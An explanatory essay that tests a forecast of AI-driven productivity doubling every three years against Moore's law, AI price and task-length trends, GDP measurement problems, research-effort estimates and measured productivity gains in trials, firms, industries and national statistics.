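Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, reported in 1965 that the number of components chip-makers could fit on a chip at the lowest cost per component was doubling about every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept close to that pace for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. A large processor in 2022 had about 100 billion, which works out to one doubling every two years. Moore did not forecast how much people would produce with these components.

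People have since applied Moore's name to several other trends. In *The Pessimist*, a post on an economics blog, Kling relays the researcher Ilkka Tuomi's complaint that some versions of the law have transistor counts doubling every 18 months, while others have the cost of computing halving in that time. According to Tuomi, the data for either tend to show something closer to three years. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months gives a million-fold improvement, while doubling every three years gives a thousand-fold one.

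### Four different curves

People discussing AI and growth tend to conflate the number of components on a chip, the price of computing, the price of a given AI capability and the length of the tasks AI can complete.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The price of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Across the benchmarks, prices fell about 13-fold a year, halving about every three months. Roodman and Bye say this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. Such comparisons use a logarithmic scale, so the price of computing must have fallen by about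 35 percent a year, halving every 19 or 20 months.

The 13-fold figure is an average of very different rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year just after AI first reached a given score, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall faster at first because developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies that found both faster and slower declines. One found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a second.

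The task-length measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the time a person needs (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, as much as output per hour in the fast half would grow in ten years.

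| Curve | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Up 41% | 2 years |
| Price of computing | Down about 35% | 1.6 years |
| Price of a fixed AI benchmark score | Down about 92% (13-fold) | 3.2 months |
| Length of task AI completes half the time | Up about 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Output per hour in the fast half (the forecast) | Up 26% | 3 years |

### Why none of the curves is output per hour

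All four curves describe tools, while the forecast concerns how much an hour of work produces across half the economy. Cheaper tools reduce the software bill but not the hours of work, as in the insurance office. The forecast is therefore less modest than it looks next to the two AI curves.

Benchmark questions also come with an answer key. A reader who replied to Roodman and Bye pointed out that real work includes failed attempts, checking, and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the full cost of a finished job to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Another asked how much of the decline was due to AI companies selling at a loss. Total spending can also rise while the price of last year's capability falls. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

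Time horizons measure tasks by the hours a person would need to do them without AI. This unit makes them look closer to productivity, but calculating output per hour also requires counting the time people spend instructing the AI, checking its work and redoing what it gets wrong. Suppose a programmer has a job that takes 10 hours by hand, and an AI with a time horizon of 10 hours, which means it fails at half of such jobs. She spends 2 hours briefing the AI and checking its work, and does the job herself if it fails. The job then takes her 7 hours on average, so her output per hour is 1.4 times what it was.

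Suppose the AI is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work. If its time horizon doubles to 20 hours, its chance of finishing the 10-hour job rises to 71 percent and her average time falls to 4.9 hours. At a horizon of 80 hours, the chance is 92 percent and she needs 2.8 hours on average. This eightfold increase in the horizon raises her output per hour from 1.4 to 3.5 times its original level. Her output per hour can't exceed 5 times that level unless the 2 hours of briefing and checking also shrink, and the time horizon doesn't measure those hours.

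Tests on real work show a similar gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities.

### What cheaper computing did for productivity

Computing is the best available example of a technology that improved at the forecast's pace for decades. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, mostly after the Second World War. He also found that the price of computing had fallen considerably faster than official statistics showed.

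Hulten's rule gives a rough estimate of how much such progress adds to economic growth. In an illustration by Kling, computing makes up 6 percent of the economy and its productivity grows by 20 percent a year, so it adds 1.2 percentage points to annual growth.

David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel measured how much information technology contributed to American productivity growth in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, and information technology accounted for roughly half of that. From 1995 to 2004 growth was about 3.1 percent a year, and information technology contributed 1.5 percentage points. About half of that contribution came from making computers, chips, software and communications equipment more efficiently, and the rest came from other businesses buying more of them.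 After 2004 the contribution fell to about 0.6 points, and productivity growth returned to 1.6 percent.

In its best nine years, computing added 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. In the three-year example, the fast half adds about 12 points in the first year, eight times as much. The difference comes from computing's small share of the economy, since computing itself improved faster than the example's 26 percent a year. Even at the peak of the dot-com boom, computers earned only 4.3 percent of American business income on Jones and Tonetti's figures, and the share then shrank. Moore's law is a precedent for the speed of improvement in the forecast, but not for improvement that fast across half of output.

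Official statistics may understate the later progress. In a separate study of microprocessors, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that quality-adjusted prices were still falling by roughly 40 percent a year around 2010, when the official index showed single-digit declines. The official method relied on Intel cutting the prices of its older chips when new ones came out, and Intel had stopped doing so. Even an error this large had only a small effect on measured GDP growth. If a product makes up 1 percent of GDP and statisticians understate its annual price decline by 35 percentage points, they understate GDP growth by about 0.35 percentage points.

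### Kurzweil's forecast against the record

Kurzweil's 2001 essay offers an early test of the idea that progress in computing will speed up growth across the whole economy. If growth had started at 3.5 percent that year and the growth rate had doubled every decade, American output in 2024 would have been between six and seven times its 2001 level. Real GDP was actually about 1.6 times its 2001 level. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years, which FAI attributes to the start of the housing bubble in 2004 and the rebound from the pandemic recession in 2021. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but about seven years later the United States entered an exceptionally long and deep one.

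Computers kept improving throughout, so the mistake was in predicting how much they would enlarge the economy. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which FAI quotes at length, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, but argued that the figures omitted several trillion dollars of output. The IBM computer he used as a student cost about $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars.

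That is true of GDP in current dollars. Real GDP is different, because American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since 1985. If this year's machine costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, they record a large fall in price and a matching rise in output.

Kurzweil's better argument concerns free services. He reasoned that someone who could earn $20 by mowing a neighbour's lawn but spends the time on TikTok must value TikTok at $20 or more. He priced Americans' time on social media this way and estimated a benefit of over $1 trillion a year, compared with the $36 billion in advertising revenue that GDP includes. Much of that benefit is probably not new, since by the same reasoning an evening of television in 1965 was also worth an evening's wages. Even the full trillion is about 5 percent of American GDP in 2020, and spread over two decades it would add less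 than a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. For the 2001 forecast to be correct, the output missing from GDP would have to be about three times as large as GDP itself.

### Real GDP when prices collapse

Even if statisticians could count every service and adjust perfectly for quality, they would still face a deeper measurement problem. They need prices to add apples to computers, and when relative prices change a great deal, the result depends on which year's prices they use.

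Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives an example with two goods. In the first year an economy produces 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each at $1 a unit. Then someone discovers a better way to make brass, its price drops to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. Output triples from $6 to $18 when measured at the old prices, but rises 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

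Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, measured growth using the prices of a single base year. In a 1995 article quoted by readers of Wentworth's post, the BEA explained that it was changing its method because its growth estimates had become "highly sensitive to the arbitrary choice of the base year", and that the fall in computer prices had made the problem urgent. The BEA now uses chaining. It calculates growth from each year to the next at both years' prices, averages the two results, and multiplies the yearly changes together. In the apples and brass example, a single step of this kind gives growth of 2.0 times. If the price of brass fell gradually over many years, chaining would give 1.95 times.

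The same calculation works for the three-year example. With an elasticity of 0.5, the fast half produces 4.8 times its original output after ten years. The slow half produces 1.5 times its original output, because workers have moved into it. Total output is 3.2 times as high at the original prices. It is 1.8 times as high at the prices of year ten, when the fast half's products cost a tenth as much relative to the slow half's. Chaining gives about 2.3, the same as the formula in the previous section. If the forecast came true in this form, the official method would record it correctly.

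Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. A smooth GDP curve is therefore poor evidence that technology advances smoothly, and the curve could stay smooth even after a huge jump in AI. The point about evidence is a useful warning to anyone who extrapolates from GDP, but the claim that the curve could stay smooth goes too far for a change that covers half of output. Wentworth's main calculation uses recent prices throughout, and he accepts that under chaining, rapid growth in one sector raises GDP growth for a few years before the sector loses its weight. In the three-year example, GDP grows by more than 11 percent in the first year whatever the elasticity, which would be easy to notice.

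People disagree about whether the shrinking weight is a flaw. One reader replied to Wentworth that transistors did more important work in 1960, when they planned the paths of moon missions, than the extra ones do now in phones that play videos. A price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers, so a good loses weight when buyers have little use for more of it. Another reader showed that if people always spend the same share of their income on each good, chained GDP tracks their welfare exactly, however far prices fall. However, prices leave out consumer surplus, the benefit people get from units they would have bought even at a much higher price.

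New products are harder to account for. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell imagined people whose only consumer good is horses. They would rather have five horses than one, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. A single measure of consumption can't express that limit, because it doubles whenever the number of horses doubles. Trammell described a typical life cycle in which a new good starts out expensive and accounts for almost none of GDP. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more that its share grows, until they have nearly enough and the share shrinks. GDP at any time therefore consists mainly of goods in the middle of the cycle, and its growth mainly reflects theirs. Trammell thinks this could hold measured growth down for a while even after full automation, though he would find it strange if growth stayed as low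 as today's indefinitely.

Growth in chained GDP can also depend on the order of events. Trammell imagines two histories of the United States that share the same economy in 1950 and in 2025, but in one the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Chained GDP growth can differ between the two because a good counts for more if it grows quickly while its share of spending is high. A reader of Wentworth's post gives the extreme case of a pill that adds 30 healthy years to people's lives. The pill would raise GDP a great deal if it started out expensive and slowly became cheaper. If it sold for pennies from the first day, it would add almost nothing, and GDP might fall as people stopped buying other healthcare.

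These problems are serious for a forecast that the gains will come from goods and services nobody can buy today. They matter much less for a forecast about half of current output, because things like insurance claims, tax returns and car parts already have prices.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law depended on a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year for four decades to keep the pace of improvement steady. Kling reports Tuomi's argument that chips improved because customers wanted better ones, and that economists should not treat the progress as something that arrived on its own.

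In the American economy as a whole, a given rate of productivity growth has required much faster growth in research than it has in chip-making. Trammell told Epoch AI that, on the same paper's estimates for the past century, research inputs have to grow three times as fast as productivity to sustain its growth. For productivity to double every three years, research inputs would then have to double every year, a thousandfold increase in a decade. If research raised productivity as readily in the fast half as it has in chip-making, research inputs would need to grow by only about 5 percent a year.

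The right figure for half the economy is probably much nearer to the average than to the figure for chips. Chips are a single industry, chosen as an example because it improved so quickly, while half of output would have to include many of the ordinary industries behind the average. However, Trammell mentions work by James Bessen, who argues that ideas have not become harder to find and that firms spend a growing share of their research budgets on taking business from one another. If he is even partly right, research aimed at real improvements could achieve more than the average implies, though firms would have the same reasons to use AI researchers to take business from one another.

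Before productivity growth can be sustained at 26 percent a year, it must first rise to that rate from about 2 percent. If progress is proportional to research effort, this requires about twelve times as much effort. The number of human researchers cannot grow that much, so the forecast depends on AI doing most of the research.

### Could AI supply the research?

The argument that half of economic output could double in productivity every few years starts with AI research, where better AI would produce better AI researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out the conditions under which this loop would accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. In the model, research consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency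 is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, progress runs into the ceiling from the two-sector formula, because it is limited by the tasks that only people can do. The loop also fails to accelerate if only capability improves. AI can then do more kinds of task, but the same computers have to cover all of them, so the total amount of research labour doesn't grow, while each new improvement takes more research than the last. For the loop to accelerate, every doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that the human tasks impose.

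Tadepalli estimates both from recent trends, using continuous growth rates, on which 0.69 a year is a doubling. Efficiency has grown at 0.92 and research staff at AI companies at 0.86, so

efficiency ratio = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

and anything above 1 passes. The capability ratio uses METR's time horizons. Horizons grew at 1.93 a year, and software accounts for 46 percent of that, with larger training runs providing the rest. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks,

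capability ratio = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Capability meets its condition easily, but efficiency only barely does. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on how he chose the ranges. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases. The sources also differ more on efficiency than on any other input. One estimate of the efficiency gains that don't depend on scale, based on retraining old systems with and without particular innovations, is only 0.09 a year.

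Newer figures make the loop look stronger. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the capability ratio to about 4.1. AI prices fall 13-fold a year, and if all of that fall beyond the part due to cheaper computing came from gains in efficiency, the efficiency ratio would be 2.5. That figure is too high, because competition and subsidies lower prices without making AI more efficient. Roodman and Bye found a slower price decline two years after AI first reaches a score. This slower rate is less open to the same objection and gives a ratio of about 1.3.

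METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually close access to the company, also provides some direct evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

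Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which may be the loop's tightest limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed without any sign of this limit rules out the strongest claims some economists have made about it. Davidson still thinks the limit could take effect later, and that an explosion is far from inevitable.

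Success in AI research would not by itself give half the economy the research it needs. Tadepalli's estimates cover only AI research, but his ceiling on research output applies to any field in which some tasks still need people. With his elasticity of 0.61, a twelvefold rise in research effort in the fast half's industries would require AI to take over roughly 60 percent of their research tasks, even if AI labour were unlimited. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would require about 80 percent. Doubling research effort every year after that would require AI to automate 24 percent of the remaining human tasks each year at the higher elasticity and 38 percent at the lower one.

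The supply of AI labour looks sufficient for this. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate means that a given computer does 2.5 times as much AI work each year as the year before, and Epoch AI estimates that hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year. Together, these estimates imply that the supply of AI labour grows more than elevenfold a year, although research would have to compete with every other use for it.

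The pace of automation is much less certain. METR's trend in software tasks, as converted by Tadepalli, would mean automating about 92 percent of the remaining work every year, far more than the forecast requires. Jones and Tonetti's historical rates, which cover all business tasks and not only research, fall far short of the requirement, at 1.7 percent a year for American business and 4 percent for the computer industry. Research on accounting software or insurance pricing may well follow METR's trend, since computers can run most of the experiments. Research on crops, drugs or building materials includes steps that adding researchers would not speed up. Trammell gives the example of an assembly line, which no number of engineers could improve without limit in five minutes. AI that was better than people at choosing experiments could run fewer of them, but a trial that follows patients for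 two years would still take two years.

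## Checking the forecast against measured productivity gains

By the end of 2026, researchers had measured AI's effect on productivity in single tasks, companies, industries and the United States as a whole. Productivity nearly doubled in some tasks, but the gains were smaller at each wider level. National output per hour grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with about 12 percent in the first year of the three-year example.

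### Single tasks

If productivity on a task grows as forecast, a job that takes eight hours today will take four hours in three years and two hours in six. That time includes instructing the AI and checking its work, and it falls by about 21 percent a year.

The newest randomised evidence shows close to one such halving. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant tried to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model extra training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

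Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the 1.8 is the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole. That makes it more relevant to the forecast than most trials, because repeated doubling requires each generation of tools to improve on the last. The two models came out much less than three years apart, so productivity on this job was rising faster than the forecast requires. But the job suits AI unusually well, because a computer can measure a script's running time immediately, which lets an AI try many changes and keep the ones that work.

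AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR recently asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models worked alone on these tasks, so people might still work faster with their help.

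The gain can also depend on who does the work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which product managers and professional designers made a standard series of edits to a social media app's design. AI tools saved the product managers time on the simpler edits, while the designers saved time only on the most complex one.

In the best-known trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed that it had sped them up. METR ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the summary).

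METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new developers 4 percent less. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial was missing some of the tasks where AI helps most. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something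 else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Results from customer support look more clearly positive. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a large field study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced workers gained little.

Breast cancer screening is a good case to work through in full. Gommers and colleagues reported the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial, which the medical news site ecancer described that month, had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading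 workload. If each reading takes as long as before, an hour of a radiologist's time now covers

1 / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.8

times as many screenings.

This almost doubles productivity, but only for one task within one specialty. Suppose a breast radiologist spends 30 percent of her hours reading screening images and the rest on biopsies, other scans and patients (these shares are invented). Her old workload now takes about 87 percent as long (70 + 30 × 0.56), so her output per hour rises by 15 percent. If radiologists like her account for 1 percent of a hospital's working hours, the hospital saves about 0.13 percent of its hours.

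A second doubling would be harder. Two radiologists normally read each examination, so if one of them must still look at every image, the workload can fall by half at most. The trial achieved most of that reduction. To cut the workload by more than half, health services would have to let AI clear some images that no radiologist had seen, and regulators and patients would have to accept this.

The table converts these results into output per hour. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals where METR gives them.

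| Work | Comparison | Measured change | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a training script, 2026 | Newer AI against older AI | 4.4 hours instead of 8 | 1.8 times |
| Open-source software, early 2025 | AI against no AI | 19% more time | 0.84 times (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Open-source software, from August 2025, returning developers | AI against no AI | 18% less time | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
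| Open-source software, from August 2025, new developers | AI against no AI | 4% less time | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Customer support | AI against no AI | 14% more output | 1.14 times |
| Reading mammograms | AI against no AI | 44% less reading | 1.8 times |

Testing for a second doubling requires a lasting comparison group, which companies rarely keep. In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI system that handled some of their chats. The experiment lasted 17 days, and Alibaba began giving the system to everyone else the next day, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). METR's fixed task doesn't need a lasting comparison group, because researchers can repeat the same job with each new model and multiply the gains together.

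### Companies

A company that matched the forecast would produce twice as much per hour of work in 2029 as in 2026. The most striking company figure so far is for computer code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Infobae's October 2026 report on the filing adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, or about five and a half doublings in a little over two years.

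However, code is an input to a product, and more of it does not necessarily make the product better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026 and said that even this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower.

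Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined how much more research the eightfold figure would imply. In every model Kwa considered, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

The two-sector formula gives a similar answer. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code implies 2.7 to 2.9 times as much research, for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. But if half of the new code is padding, useful code has only quadrupled, and the estimate at an elasticity of one falls to 2 times. Some padding is likely, because AI often writes longer code than a task needs. The jump from 8 times to 45 times within one quarter is another reason to doubt that code volume measures useful work, although the two figures use different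 base years.

The pace at which Anthropic's models improve is a better measure of its researchers' output. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of a rough doubling in this pace applies only to well-defined tasks. The estimate falls to as little as 1.1 times under some ways of analysing the benchmarks, and to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Research staff at AI companies has also been growing quickly, so output per hour of research may have risen by less than the pace of improvement. Anthropic is also close to the most favourable case, since its staff build the tool they are using.

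Most companies report much smaller effects. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80 percent said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, even though more organisations had moved from trials to wider use. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its impact as significant.

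Costs are a better test of productivity than profit, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers. At the forecast's pace, hours per unit of output fall by 21 percent a year, so if pay and output stay the same, costs should fall by nearly that much in a department that spends most of its money on wages. McKinsey asked respondents how AI had changed costs in each business function over the past 12 months. No more than 7 percent of respondents in any function reported a cut of 20 percent or more, and the most common saving was 10 percent or less.

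These answers are impressions, and respondents may not know what their department's costs would have been without AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also point out in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that McKinsey used a convenience sample with many large corporations, which use AI far more than small firms do. The survey therefore probably overstates the effect on a typical company.

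### Why faster tasks add less to total output

People tend to give AI the tasks it does best, which can inflate measured gains. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR's researcher called this a soft upper bound and thought the true gain was substantially lower. The records cover only work that staff chose to do with Claude Code, and may include tasks nobody would have done if they had taken a whole day. In METR's trials with developers, selection had the opposite effect, because people kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trials.

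Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Frey calls this the "verification tax" and argues that earlier computers largely avoided it. Spreadsheet arithmetic is reliable, but AI can produce a wrong answer that looks right, so someone with the relevant expertise still has to read it. Frey's example is a court motion filed by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, with citations that AI had made up. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

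Frey acknowledges that the tax varies widely between kinds of work. It is low in customer support, where answers are fairly standard, and high in medicine or finance, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. He cites METR's trial from early 2025 as evidence that checking can wipe out the whole gain. METR now thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did then, so the tax seems to have fallen, at least in software.

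Workers don't spend all the time they have left after checking the AI's output on equally valuable work. Someone who finishes a report two hours early may start on a less important one, polish the first one or go home. Going home early raises measured national productivity only if the employer records fewer hours. Some of the developers in METR's follow-up said they switched to different types of task that suited the AI when they had AI agents, and METR warns that the time saved may therefore not match the value gained.

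AI can also change the quality of the work. Some developers told METR that their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. If the AI version is worse, a colleague or customer may have to spend time fixing it later, and a trial that stops timing when the developer finishes will not count those hours. AI can also improve quality, as in the mammography trial, where the radiologists found more cancers in less time.

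These effects add up quickly. In another invented example, an insurance analyst spends 16 hours of her 40-hour week on reports, and AI lets her draft them four times as fast.

| After allowing for | Output per hour |
|---|---|
| Faster drafting, counting reports only | 4.0 times |
| The 24 hours a week she spends on other work | 1.43 times |
| 4 hours a week of checking | 1.25 times |
| Half of the 8 hours saved going to work worth half as much | 1.19 times |
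| 5 percent of everything she produces turning out to be useless | 1.13 times |

Even if the AI drafted the reports instantly, her output per hour would rise by only 26 percent, and the forecast requires a gain that large every year. To keep up with the forecast, AI would have to take over the checking and then most of the other 24 hours, because the tasks it doesn't speed up limit the total gain (Amdahl's law).

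More of the gain can disappear between a company and its industry. If an insurer uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from its rivals, its own sales per hour go up, but the industry may not sell any more insurance. Gains can also grow at the wider level when a company redesigns a whole process instead of speeding up single steps. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has found a still small group of users who hand complete workflows to AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks.

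### Industries

The sectors that already use AI most are the obvious candidates for the fast half. In the United States, these are information, financial services and professional services. If the forecast held for them, their output per hour would grow by 26 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not report any of the three separately in its quarterly productivity release, so the test has to rely on comparisons over longer periods.

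In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the economist Chad Syverson compared sectors' AI use with changes in their contributions to national productivity growth. He calculated each sector's contribution by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of all hours worked, then measured how that contribution changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25. He measured AI use as the share of the sector's companies that used AI in 2025, giving more weight to larger employers.

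Productivity accelerated more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity accelerated sharply although it uses little AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson admits that excluding it is statistically questionable. The later period also begins three years before ChatGPT came out, so some of the acceleration he measures must have other causes.

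A sector growing at the forecast's pace would be easy to spot in such a comparison. If it accounted for a tenth of all hours, it alone would contribute 2.6 percentage points a year, more than the whole economy's productivity growth.

Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics sees clearer signs in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Ma quotes his conclusion that AI must be making a large contribution to productivity growth. Output per worker necessarily rises when output grows and employment falls, but productivity in this industry was already rising quickly decades before generative AI. Brown also notes that some of the earlier job cuts followed overhiring in the pandemic. Productivity growth well above the industry's past rate would be better evidence of AI's contribution.

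The official quarterly figures do cover two other large groups. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by just 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. Among nonfinancial corporations, it rose by 5.0 percent over the latest year. That rate is fast by American standards and would double output per hour in about 14 years if it lasted. However, this group includes manufacturers and retailers and leaves out banks and insurers, so it is a poor measure of AI's effect on productivity.

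### The United States as a whole

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later it revised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. It also revised the increase over the whole year from 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to 2.4 percent. The 1.3-percentage-point revision to the quarterly rate is as large as the acceleration that economists are arguing about, so a single quarter is very weak evidence either way.

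Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019 but almost the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. At the latest annual rate of 2.4 percent, output per hour would double in 29 years.

These numbers also limit how much of the economy can already have productivity growth at the forecast's pace. Suppose productivity is growing by 26 percent a year in one part of the economy and by 1.5 percent, the 2007 to 2019 rate, in the rest. By Hulten's rule, the fast part would make up less than 4 percent of output. If productivity in the rest were not growing at all, the fast part could be 9 percent.

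Economists disagree about whether AI has started to raise national productivity. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that it has. He calculated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4 percent. Ma explains that new data had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than economists had thought. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in American employment, productivity or inflation.

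Suppose Brynjolfsson is right, AI caused the whole increase of 1.3 percentage points, and all of it came from half of the economy. Productivity growth in that half would then have risen by 2.6 points, which is a tenth of the growth the forecast requires.

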